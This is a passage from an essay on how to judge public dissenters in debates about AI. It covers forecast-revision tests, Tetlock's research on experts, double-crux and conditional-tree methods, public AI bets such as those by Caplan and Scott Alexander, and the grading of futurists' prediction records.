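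A forecaster who starts at 20 percent has uncertainty of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Settling the question removes all of that uncertainty, so the movement should average 0.16. If the answer arrives all at once, the forecast jumps to 100 percent one time in five, with movement of 0.8² = 0.64, and drops to 0 four times in five, with movement of 0.2² = 0.04. The average is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Another forecaster goes from 20 to 50, back to 20, to 50 again, back to 20 and finally to 0. The movement is 4 × 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.40, two and a half times the expected amount. This forecaster seems to be overreacting to each story.

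But it may only look that way, because news sometimes does reverse itself and the rule applies only to averages. Augenblick and Rabin show that the chance of a rational forecaster reaching a given amount of movement can't exceed the starting uncertainty divided by that amount. Here that is 0.16 / 0.40, so rational forecasters might move this much up to 40 percent of the time. A single path with very little movement is even weaker evidence. Suppose someone expects a politician to win unless he makes a blunder. Each day without one raises the forecast slightly, and by election day the forecaster is certain after almost no movement, without having made a mistake.

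An observer therefore needs many questions. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when total movement is at least 3, which would take about 19 settled questions that each started at 20 percent. Few public dissenters state probabilities for that many questions that are later settled.

When the two economists applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters from the tournament, they found 20 percent more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others. Atanasov and colleagues ran the test on their own volunteers and found that only those who took small steps came close to the rational standard. People can be much further off outside tournaments. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) studied what Americans expected to earn and found that movement was 518 percent of the fall in uncertainty.

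A dissenter who never reads unwelcome news can pass the test, because their forecasts look like those of a rational person who has not yet heard it. The test more easily catches people who change their forecasts too much than people who avoid unwelcome news.

An observer cannot judge a revised date without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. In arguments about AI, people often revise a date instead of a probability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has changed its dates for the arrival of powerful AI, and the AI critic Ed Zitron has dropped dates of his own. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no sequence of revised estimates, however wild, shows that a person is irrational unless we know how uncertain that person was. Moving an expected date by three years means little for someone who thought it could be off by twenty, and a great deal for someone who thought it could be off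 by one. An observer should therefore ask forecasters for a range as well as a date.

### What experts do when a forecast fails

Tetlock's earlier study of foxes and hedgehogs is the main evidence on people who should have revised their beliefs and did not. *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007) describes what Tetlock saw in the 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in the Soviet Union. Liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was dangerous, conservatives had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent, and advisers on both sides explained away their wrong predictions.

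Tetlock collected forecasts from experts for almost twenty years. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field. For each question, they divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength. Tetlock later compared how far they changed their minds with how far they should have, given the odds they had stated.

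Suppose an expert is 80 percent sure of a theory. The theory makes some event 90 percent likely, a rival theory makes it 30 percent likely, and the event does not happen. The expert's confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 36 percent

which is a drop of 44 points. When they were wrong, Tetlock's foxes moved 59 percent of the required distance and his hedgehogs 19 percent. In this example the fox would end at about 54 percent and the hedgehog at about 72. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong. But when events proved them right, as LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, reports, hedgehogs moved 80 percent of the required distance and foxes 60 percent. The foxes responded to good and bad news about equally, while the hedgehogs learned mostly from their successes.

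An observer can check whether a dissenter is quicker to accept evidence for their view than evidence against it. This is a better sign of motivated contrarianism than slowness alone, because a slow reviser may just be cautious, and a cautious person would be equally slow to accept both kinds of evidence.

LeCompte lists seven defences that experts used to avoid revising. Any of them can be true, so it helps to know what an honest use looks like. Four come up often in arguments about AI:

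- "I was almost right." This is fair if the margin was small on a measure that people had agreed on beforehand. If someone predicted that a system would pass an exam and it fell one mark short, they should lose less confidence than if it had scored zero. They must also allow rivals the same excuse. Collins reports that Tetlock's experts often called their own failures near misses, and almost never said the same of other people's.
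- "Only the timing was off." This is fair if the forecaster had spread the probability over several dates, but it still has a price. Suppose someone gave an event a 50 percent chance within two years, 25 percent in the three years after that, and 25 percent of never happening. If two years pass and it has not happened, the chance that it ever will falls from 75 to 50 percent. Someone who moves the date and keeps the same confidence has learned nothing from being wrong.
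- "Something happened that nobody could have foreseen." This is fair if the event really did change the outcome, as a war that closed the main chip factories might. But a forecaster who says 90 percent has left 10 percent for surprises, and should need this excuse about one time in ten. It is also worth asking whether the forecaster takes credit when a surprise helps.
- "It was the right mistake to make." In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock gave the example of someone who had wrongly said that a country possessed weapons of mass destruction, and who then argued that it was better to overestimate the danger than to underestimate it. This is fair if the person gave a low probability and recommended precautions anyway. Someone who said there was a 10 percent chance that a new AI system would help criminals do great harm, and wanted safeguards, has nothing to take back if no harm comes.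 Someone who said that it was nearly certain does. The same applies to a doubter who says it was safer to underrate a product than to waste money on it.

The other defences are that the question was badly designed, the future is unpredictable, and the forecaster had bad luck. Complaints about a question are more believable when people make them before they know the answer. Anyone who thinks the future is unpredictable should have given cautious forecasts from the start, yet Collins notes that experts who began by trusting their own forecasts ended up sounding as if they thought forecasting was futile.

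Tetlock also tested whether the experts' excuses had merit by rescoring their forecasts, with partial credit for near misses and allowances for people who thought one kind of error was worse than another. The hedgehogs caught up only when the adjustments were implausibly large. The excuses together therefore did not explain the hedgehogs' poor record, though a particular excuse may still have been sound.

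LeCompte reports that experts also remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been and their rivals' as less accurate, and that hedgehogs did this more. An observer should therefore check the original forecast instead of relying on anyone's later account of it, even that of a dissenter who seems honest.

### When not moving is right

Most news should change a belief only slightly. Suppose a dissenter thinks a claim is 20 percent likely, and hears of a result that is 1.1 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.275, and the probability from 20 to about 22 percent. Failing to announce so small a change is not a sign of stubbornness. A result ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false should move the same person to about 71 percent.

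Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment, and in data from betting and financial markets, that people tend to react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. This may explain why the forecasters in the tournament moved too much by Augenblick and Rabin's test, yet would have had slightly better final scores if they had moved further. They may have moved too far on minor news and not far enough on important news.

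A dissenter who ignores a fuss about a product demonstration may therefore be reasoning better than the people who accuse them of ignoring evidence. But weak evidence adds up if the pieces are independent. Ten results that each favour a claim by a ratio of 1.1 multiply its odds by about 2.6, which raises its probability from 20 percent to 39 percent. Someone can have a good reason to dismiss each result and still be wrong to stay at 20 percent. So it is fairer to judge dissenters by how their beliefs change over a year or two than by their reaction to one week's news.

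### When moving is only noise or fashion

Frequent revision can also mean that a person is chasing headlines. Atanasov and colleagues think revising more often helped their volunteers partly because the group revised so seldom, about once per question. Superforecasters averaged 5.1 forecasts per question, and among them the link between frequency and accuracy was about a third weaker and could have been due to chance. At some point, extra revisions stop helping and may start to hurt.

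Some people also revise to look diligent. Atanasov and colleagues discuss a 2009 study by Fildes and colleagues in which supply-chain experts could adjust a statistical model's forecasts. Large adjustments improved the forecasts and small ones made them worse, perhaps because the experts made the small ones to show they were paying attention.

Revisions that follow fashion are harder to detect. A commentator who copies the average opinion each month will revise often, in small steps, and will probably be fairly accurate, but will add nothing to the average opinion. An observer can check whether a dissenter's changes follow the evidence or other commentators. Raising an estimate the week a test result appears, and explaining which part of the result mattered, is better evidence of independent judgment than raising it three months later, when everyone else has.

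### Revisions that are hard to fake

People like and reward stories about changes of mind. Atanasov notes in Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes* that job applicants asked about a time they changed their mind usually tell a canned story of sudden revelation. A pundit can similarly gain a new audience with one article announcing that they used to believe the experts, or the critics. Good forecasters rarely change their minds this way. A dramatic conversion can be honest if something dramatic caused it. Otherwise it is a poor sign, because either the earlier view was badly founded or the new one is an overreaction.

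Dissenters who publish a probability before the news arrives will find it harder to fake a revision afterward. Anyone can measure a change from "15 percent" in March to "25 percent" in June, but a dissenter who says "I've updated a lot on this" may have changed nothing. The record is more convincing if the old figure stays visible beside the new one.

Rational forecasters cannot predict the direction of their next revision, so their readers should not be able to either. If a writer's last six revisions all made AI look more dangerous, or all made it look less useful, and readers can confidently guess the seventh, the writer should probably have moved further already. Evidence does sometimes point the same way for years, so such a run is only a reason to check what prompted each change. Revisions towards a view the writer's own audience dislikes count for more, as do other concessions the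 writer has reason to avoid.

A real change of mind also affects a person's other opinions. Suppose a critic had argued that AI would not affect programmers' jobs because it couldn't write working software, and then concedes that it can. The critic now needs a new argument or a new conclusion about jobs. If the critic keeps the old conclusion and immediately offers a new reason for it, the conclusion probably never depended on the first reason. Someone pretending to change their mind can easily make the concession, but is less likely to revise all the opinions that depended on the old belief.

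## Judging dissenters by what they say would prove them wrong

Readers can ask a dissenter in advance what evidence would change their mind. Someone who holds a view because of the evidence usually knows roughly what would count against it, while a motivated contrarian often has no answer, because no observation would take away what they gain from dissenting. Readers who instead judge dissenters by how they revise their beliefs have to wait for news, and by then a dissenter may have found a reason to discount it. A dissenter who has already named the test also cannot easily complain afterwards, as some of Tetlock's experts did, that the question was badly designed.

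The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, though no number of white swans can prove it. Popper admired Einstein's theory of gravity because it predicted how far starlight would bend near the sun, and measurements during the eclipse of 1919 could have shown that Einstein was wrong. By contrast, he thought Freud's followers could explain anything a patient did, so no patient's behavior could count against their theory.

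Popper's falsifiability rule is too strict for most disputes about AI, which are about how likely something is. If someone doubts that AI will replace most programmers by 2035, one company that replaces its programmers does not refute them. It is more useful to ask what observation would change their belief a lot, and by how much. A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's mind on the larger dispute.

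### Finding a crux together

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs reasoning workshops, teaches people who disagree a method called *double crux*. The two people look for another statement that they disagree about and that both their positions depend on. If it is true, one of them will change their mind about the larger claim, and if it is false, the other will.

Suppose two accountants, Ana and Ben, disagree about whether AI will take over the preparation of tax returns. They would go through these steps:

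1. They turn the disagreement into a claim that could prove false: by the end of 2030, American accounting firms will employ fewer than half as many tax preparers as they do now. Ana thinks this likely and Ben does not.
2. Each writes down separately what would change their mind. Ana would give up her view if AI systems still made more mistakes than junior staff on messy client records, or if a person still had to check every return in full. Ben would give up his if AI systems matched junior staff on messy records.
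3. They compare lists. Both have named accuracy on messy records, and they disagree about it, since Ana expects AI to match junior staff by the end of 2027 and Ben does not.
4. They imagine that the answer has arrived and ask themselves whether they would really change their minds. Ben pictures a trial in which the AI systems match the staff. He realises that he still wouldn't expect firms to cut jobs, because someone has to sign each return and answer for its mistakes. Accuracy was not his crux after all.
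5. They search again. Ben says he would change his mind if insurers agreed to cover firms whose staff check only a sample of the returns that AI prepares. Ana has already written that full checking would defeat her view. They settle on whether any large insurer will offer such cover by the end of 2028.

Ana and Ben still disagree, but now about something they can look up. The fourth step is the one people are most likely to skip in public. If Ben had skipped it, he would have responded to the accuracy results by keeping his conclusion and giving a new reason for it, and onlookers would have taken him for a motivated contrarian.

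CFAR's evidence for double crux comes from experience in its workshops, not from a controlled trial, and it says its advice on how to find cruxes is the weakest part. The method also needs good faith on both sides, which is scarce in public arguments. But a dissenter can do half of it alone by publishing what would change their mind. Some dissenters won't have a single answer. CFAR mentions people whose belief has eight supports, any five of which would be enough to sustain it, and they can honestly say so.

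### How much a crux is worth

A dissenter can name a crux and still risk almost nothing. Suppose a doubter gives a 10 percent chance that AI will do most office work by 2035. The doubter's crux is whether a large bank will hand all its customer service to AI next year, which they think 20 percent likely. If it happens, their belief will rise to 30 percent, and if not, it will fall to 5 percent. The value of the crux is the expected squared change in belief:

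value = chance it happens × (belief if it happens − belief now)² + chance it does not × (belief if it does not − belief now)²

= 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.10)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.10)² = 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.010

The doubter's 10 percent forecast has an uncertainty of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 by Augenblick and Rabin's measure, and only a crux that settled the whole matter would remove all of it. The bank question would remove about 11 percent of it on average, which is a lot for a question that will be answered within a year. The table compares the bank question with two weaker cruxes that the same person might name.

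| Possible crux | Chance it happens | Belief if it happens | Belief if it does not | Value | Share of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large bank hands all its customer service to AI next year | 20% | 30% | 5% | 0.010 | 11% |
| AI takes over the whole of a national government next year | 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.0006 | 0.7% |
| Some new model sets a record on a popular test next year | 95% | 10.1% | 8.1% | 0.00002 | 0.02% |

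A strong crux is a question that could easily go either way, and either answer would noticeably change the person's belief. The government takeover sounds like a brave crux because it would change the doubter's belief so much, but the doubter is almost sure it won't happen. The record is almost certain and would hardly change their belief.

The numbers also have to be consistent. The two possible future beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the present one, as they do here (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10). Someone who says the bank's decision would raise their belief to 30 percent, but its absence would leave them at 10, has made a mistake, because the average is then 14. An onlooker can often spot this kind of mistake without numbers. If a campaigner would treat a serious AI accident next year as strong evidence of danger, a year without one should reassure them a little.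 Likewise, if a doubter would treat a failed product launch as proof that AI is overrated, a successful launch should count against their view.

### Asking experts for their cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock works with, has used this idea to find out which questions matter most in the dispute over AI risk. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They first asked each person how likely it was that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Then they asked for events that would raise this probability a lot and that the person thought had at least a 10 percent chance of happening by an early date such as 2030. The person chose the best event, made it more specific and gave a new probability of the population collapse, assuming the event had happened. Starting from there,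 they did the same for later dates. The result is a *conditional tree*, a diagram of possible events in which each branch shows how the final probability would change.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact conditions. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would do any of several things, such as keeping at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it did or did not happen.

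McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by how much each would change these beliefs on average, as a share of the largest change it could make. Their formula uses logarithms instead of squares, but the results are similar. For the doubter and the bank, it gives about 14 percent instead of 11.

The researchers compared 13 questions from their interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones, and among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative. The comparison somewhat favored the interview questions, since the sites had not chosen theirs to inform forecasts of extinction. Even the best interview question, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, would remove only about 6 percent of the superforecasters' uncertainty.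 The superforecasters also spent no more than a minute on each estimate, and nobody will know whether they change their minds as they predicted until the questions start to close in 2030.

Interviewees answering in good faith also tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events as cruxes rather than likelier, duller ones, even though the researchers had set a minimum probability of 10 percent and offered $1,000 for the best questions. So a dissenter who names a far-fetched crux may not have thought about how likely it is. An onlooker should ask the dissenter for a probability before judging their motives.

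A question can also matter much more to one side than to the other. Experts who were worried about AI tended to find questions about *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, more informative than the superforecasters did. The superforecasters, who were less worried, cared more about concrete harm. McCaslin and colleagues therefore also measured how much an answer would narrow the gap between two people. An event that raised both people's estimates equally would be informative to each of them but would not reduce their disagreement.

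### What makes a statement testable

A crux is of little use if people can argue afterwards about whether it happened, so it needs a date, a measure, a threshold and a judge. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager with all four. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person that AI would soon bring explosive growth to the US economy.

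- The date is the end of 2033. Without one, "AI will transform the economy" can never be wrong, only late.
- The measure is the US government's official figure for output per person, adjusted for inflation. The bettors even specified that only human beings count as people, in case statisticians ever include AI systems in the population. A number is not enough without a clear measure. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. He did not say whose code, or whether throwaway scripts counted.
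- The threshold is a quarter in which output per person is at least 15 percent above its highest level up to a year earlier. The bettors used the earlier peak so that a rebound from a recession would not count. A badly set threshold can ruin a bet. Under *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic had to stay below certain limits for a crash to count. The companies passed the 2025 limits easily and, according to one commenter, probably the 2026 limits too, so that even a disaster later in the year could not have met the definition.
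- The judge is the government's statistical agency. If the bettors dispute the result they will turn to a neutral arbiter, but they have not yet chosen one, which is the weakest part of the agreement.

The side that expects fast growth staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it gains on average only if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent. By accepting the bet, Moll's side has shown only that it thinks the chance is below 20 percent, and it may still take the possibility quite seriously.

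### Making someone else's forecast precise

Sometimes a critic has to supply details that a forecast leaves out. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, in which he tried to make this forecast precise enough to be proved wrong.

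He inferred that powerful AI would be able to do nearly all AI research without human help, nearly all the scientific work that people can do remotely at any given company in most fields, and the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. The forecast would be clearly false if AI systems obviously could do none of these things by the start of July 2027. Anthropic had used words ranging from "we expect" to "could emerge", so he assumed it meant a probability of about 50 percent. His own estimate was about 6 percent. He did not name a judge, but thought employees of AI companies could easily tell whether AI had taken over their research.

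Greenblatt then worked backwards to what should happen earlier if Anthropic was right. By June 2026 AI would be making research engineers almost three times as fast, and would usually complete tasks that take an engineer two weeks. By September it would usually complete tasks that take many months, and by December it would do nearly all research engineering by itself. Greenblatt expected that by December 2026 engineers would be only about 1.75 times as fast, and AI would typically complete tasks that take nearly a day.

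He also published how he would revise his forecast. If by June 2026 AI was tripling engineers' speed and finishing tasks that take several weeks, he would raise his estimate from 6 percent to about 15. If things went as he expected, he would move his own dates slightly later, and he thought Anthropic should then admit it had been wrong.

By early December 2026 the forecast had neither come true nor clearly failed. AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, at least as much as Greenblatt had expected. AI had also advanced in mathematics, one of the fields Anthropic named. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, published in August 2026, reports that the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt conceded his bet against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal.

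On Greenblatt's timeline, Anthropic's forecast requires AI to be doing nearly all research engineering by December, which is still seven months away. He warned that people might struggle to agree even on how much AI was speeding engineers up. He also doubted that faster engineering would quickly lead to powerful AI, since engineers working ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70 percent.

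### Two bets and what the bettors said afterwards

A bet is a stronger commitment than a published crux because the loser pays and other people are watching. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm exam in labor economics, and it got a D. He thought at least 95 percent of new technologies promise far too much and deliver too little, and doubted that AI would be an exception. Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, disagreed.

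Caplan's *AI Bet!* gives the terms of his bet with Barnett. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan will grade it as he grades his students. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of the six, and otherwise Caplan wins $500. Barnett paid his stake in January 2023. Because Caplan has money on the exams he is grading, Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can throw out an unfair exam and replace it with an earlier one.

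Within three months of the bet, OpenAI had released GPT-4, which scored 73 out of 100 on the same labor economics exam. Caplan gives an A for 60. He wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he had expected perhaps a C that year, a B three years later and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He had not published those expectations beforehand, so readers can learn less from them than from the bet. But he admitted that "base rates have clearly failed me". He did not concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck.

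Caplan then considered whether GPT-4 had been lucky or had seen the exam in its training data. He gave it a midterm from a new course, for which no earlier exams existed, and it got the highest score in the class. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan calls the result "the real deal". Barnett, who had bet against Caplan, was more cautious. He graded GPT-4 on the original exam himself and also gave it an A, but wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that the margin was too small for him to be sure that it could win the bet.

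Caplan had looked for evidence against his own view and accepted it almost six years before he had to. But he still doubted that AI would soon have a dramatic effect on the economy, and he later bet against it with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays $1,000. Caplan himself decides who has won.

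Before Caplan turned from exams to world output, a reader of his first post had objected that exam results reveal little about whether AI is useful at work. If so, the exams were a weak test of his larger doubt, and he could lose the argument about them and keep most of his view without necessarily moving the goalposts. He would have done better to say in January 2023 how much an A would change his opinion of AI in general.

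Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a bet about AI image models. In June 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could usually draw the items in a complicated description but got the relationships between them wrong. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected slightly better models to fix such errors soon. Vitor, a commenter, thought the errors reflected a fundamental limit on what these systems could understand.

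They bet $100 on five descriptions, including the astronaut and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best image model ten attempts at each. Alexander would win if, for three of the five descriptions, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. If they disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

That September Alexander published *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* on Astral Codex Ten. He had tried Google's Imagen and counted three successes. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he gave a questionable robot farmer the benefit of the doubt. Readers protested. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his staff grade the pictures, and they accepted only one. The bell looked more like a globe, and the basketball, which should have been red, was closer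 to orange. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait the full three years.

In January 2024, Surge accepted a newer model's results for two of the five descriptions. On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT's 4o model got all five right at the first attempt, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. In Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander said the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, and argued that what we call understanding is only the matching of deeper patterns. He also included a harder description that 4o still got wrong. Chen's graders had prevented him from claiming the bet on a result he wanted to believe, which shows why a bet needs a judge with nothing to gain.

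The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but disagreed about what this proved. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus points out that the five descriptions had been public for three years, so companies could have trained their models on them. Within an hour he found half a dozen descriptions that 4o failed. One asked for a bear with three heads and a bicycle with no wheels, among other things.

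People often object to a test only after the result goes against them, but Marcus had raised this objection with Alexander in 2022. Bettors can address it by agreeing on a way to produce new questions instead of on the questions themselves. Caplan's bet does this by using whichever six exams he has set most recently. Alexander and Vitor could have had Gwern write five new descriptions of similar difficulty on the day of the test. But 4o also correctly drew a new description from Marcus, so training on the five old ones cannot fully explain its success.

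### Dissenters who offer no test

Some true claims cannot be tested soon. A person may believe that AI will be safe until it is far more capable than people and then very dangerous, and a decade without disasters would fit that belief. Near-term questions also seem to be of little help in judging who is right about the long run. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about short-term events and risks up to 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with people's views on the long-term risks. Even people who look for a near-term crux often struggle to find one, as did the sceptics and worriers in the institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk, and the researchers Paul Christiano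 and Eliezer Yudkowsky when they tried to find forecasts on which they differed.

To be consistent, dissenters who say that nothing before 2040 could make them less sure should also accept that nothing before then could make them more sure. Someone who says that a quiet decade would prove nothing, but cites each new accident as confirmation, is counting only the evidence that favors their view. So is a doubter who says that no demonstration could show real understanding, but cites every blunder as proof that there is none.

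Dissenters can also deliberately choose safe cruxes. They can name an event they are sure won't happen, set a date after they retire or appoint themselves as judge, much as forecasters can pad their records with near-certain predictions. Readers can detect the first trick with the value formula if the dissenter states the probabilities honestly. Cheating is harder when an opponent helps choose the crux, because the opponent will reject one that can't be resolved in their favor. Nobody has measured how much more often dissenters with strong cruxes turn out to be right, so even a strong crux is only a reason to consider a dissenter's argument, not to believe it.

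Refusing to bet is even weaker evidence. People may dislike gambling, lack the money or doubt that the other person would pay. Caplan (2016) wrote about winning a bet on unemployment against the economist Tyler Cowen. One reader understood Cowen's reservations to be that a bet ties people to a position for years, when they should feel free to change their minds.

Someone who is sincerely worried may also refuse a bet because the odds are wrong for them. In Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, he pays Greg Colburn $250 immediately, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky had accepted the same terms in 2017. Leaving aside what the $250 could earn in the meantime, taking the money is a good deal only for someone who thinks the world is at least 50 percent likely to end. A person who puts the chance at 10 percent is extremely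 worried but should still turn the bet down.

An observer can learn more from what people do after refusing a bet than from the refusal itself. Marcus declined the 2022 bet because he thought companies could train their models to pass it. Three years later he offered Alexander a prediction that failures like the ones he had found would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. The prediction has a date, but he has not defined "easy" or named a judge. He could do both by asking a neutral person to write 20 new descriptions that a teenager could check, and saying how many the best model would have to draw correctly to prove him wrong.

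## Judging dissenters by their record of past predictions

The strictest way to judge dissenters is to ignore how they argue and check how their past predictions turned out. A contrarian can learn to write "to be fair", publish small revisions, and name evidence that would change their mind but will probably never appear. It is much harder to fake a good score on a hundred predictions settled by a neutral judge.

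A record also reflects habits nobody has thought to look for. If reading foreign newspapers makes people more accurate, their scores will improve even if no psychologist studies the effect. Choosing people by their scores also works, as the superforecasters' second year showed. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), using data from a large forecasting competition, reports that small crowds of elite forecasters beat larger crowds of less accomplished ones.

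### How well past accuracy predicts future accuracy

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, collected 89 correlations from 16 papers on what accurate forecasters have in common. The papers used different questions and volunteers, so they also compared the main measures on data from one group, the 515 volunteers whose revisions Atanasov and colleagues had studied. They split each person's questions into two random halves and checked how well each measure predicted accuracy in the other half. A positive number means that people who scored higher on a measure made better forecasts.

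| What an observer knows about the forecaster | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half of the questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd's average forecast | 0.60 |
| Small revisions | 0.45 |
| Frequent revisions | 0.32 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) | 0.10 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |
| Advanced degree | −0.01 |
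| Self-rated conscientiousness | −0.13 |

Past accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy, and people's ratings of their own expertise don't predict it. Volunteers who called themselves experts on one half of the questions nearly always did so on the other half (a correlation of 0.97), but they were no more accurate than anyone else. In Tetlock's earlier study, experts who often advised governments and spoke to the media were more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33), which suggests that famous dissenters may be too.

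The same calculation as for AOT gives an above-median record a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. Such a record would raise the chance that a dissenter's claim is right from 5 percent to about 15 percent, more than any other measure in the table would, and an outstanding record would raise the chance further.

But 0.74 is the best case, because both halves of the questions came from the same years. From one tournament season to the next, the correlation was at most about 0.45, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.8 and raises the 5 percent to only 9 percent. Tetlock also asked experts about subjects inside and outside their specialty, and their calibration on the two had a correlation of 0.39. Most dissenters about AI can offer only an old record or one from another subject, so their record should count for about as much as careful revision does.

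Besides accuracy scores, the way people make and revise their forecasts gives some evidence of their skill. Even when Atanasov and Himmelstein knew how accurate people had been on dozens of questions, they could estimate skill better by also considering how close people's first forecasts were to the average, how bold those forecasts were, and how large the later revisions were.

### Grading people who never entered a tournament

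Few public dissenters have taken part in a forecasting tournament, so someone has to find and grade their old predictions. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu did this for well-known futurists. He took the names from a Wikipedia list, to avoid choosing people he already had opinions about, and graded the predictions that had come due. All of the futurists had done badly. For comparison, he added a few people he remembered as accurate, and he admits that this could bias the results.

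| Predictor | What Luu graded | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | About half of a 1997 book | 3% |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | A list on Wikipedia | 7% |
| Patrick Dixon, business author | A 1998 book | 10% |
| Steve Yegge, programmer (added from memory) | Nine predictions from 2004 | 50% |
| Bryan Caplan, economist (added from memory) | 23 bets, as Caplan reports them | 100% |

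Others, such as Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock*, had been too vague to grade.

A forecaster's measured accuracy depends heavily on who grades the predictions and how strictly. Admirers often say that Kurzweil is right 86 percent of the time, a figure that counts 127 of 147 predictions as correct or nearly so. Luu graded the list that an article cited for this figure and arrived at 7 percent. Luu counted only predictions that came true as written, and says that Yegge would get seven or eight out of nine if being roughly right were enough.

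The accurate predictors knew their subjects in detail and studied their own mistakes. When readers discussed Luu's grading of Yegge's predictions, Yegge thought they had been too generous and gave himself a lower score. The inaccurate predictors applied one or two big ideas, such as unstoppable exponential growth, to everything and advertised their successes. A futurist who gets 4 percent of 500 predictions right has 20 successes to advertise.

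Luu's emphasis on knowledge is compatible with the finding that degrees and self-rated expertise don't make predictions more accurate, because people with credentials can lack the relevant knowledge. Kaku had the credentials and argued that physicists were especially good at predicting the future, but in Luu's view he lacked a detailed understanding of the other fields he wrote about. Similarly, Kurzweil expected computer chips to improve ever faster at a time when engineering students were already learning why the old gains would soon end. An observer should therefore give more weight to how well a dissenter explains the workings of the thing in dispute than to their title. Even people with inside knowledge can be wrong, however. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

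Caplan got his perfect record by waiting for other people to make extreme claims and betting against them. He was lucky at least once, when he bet in 2008 that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020 and Britain left one month after the deadline. Luu's main reservation is that someone using this method will never predict a big change until it is almost certain. Caplan's bet against AI on his own exams, which turned against him within three months, supports this. His wins against people who expected upheaval were weak evidence of how he would do on a subject where upheaval was coming.

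The same kind of grading works on both optimists and doubters, and Luu has since applied it to the AI critic Ed Zitron. Greenberg and M. graded an optimist, Elon Musk, in *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?* They searched his posts and the news for predictions whose deadlines had passed, leaving out anything that nearly everyone expected or that Musk could easily make happen himself. Of the 43 predictions, seven (16 percent) came true on time. These included two of the 17 about Tesla and cars and two of the ten about SpaceX, but not the only one about AI.

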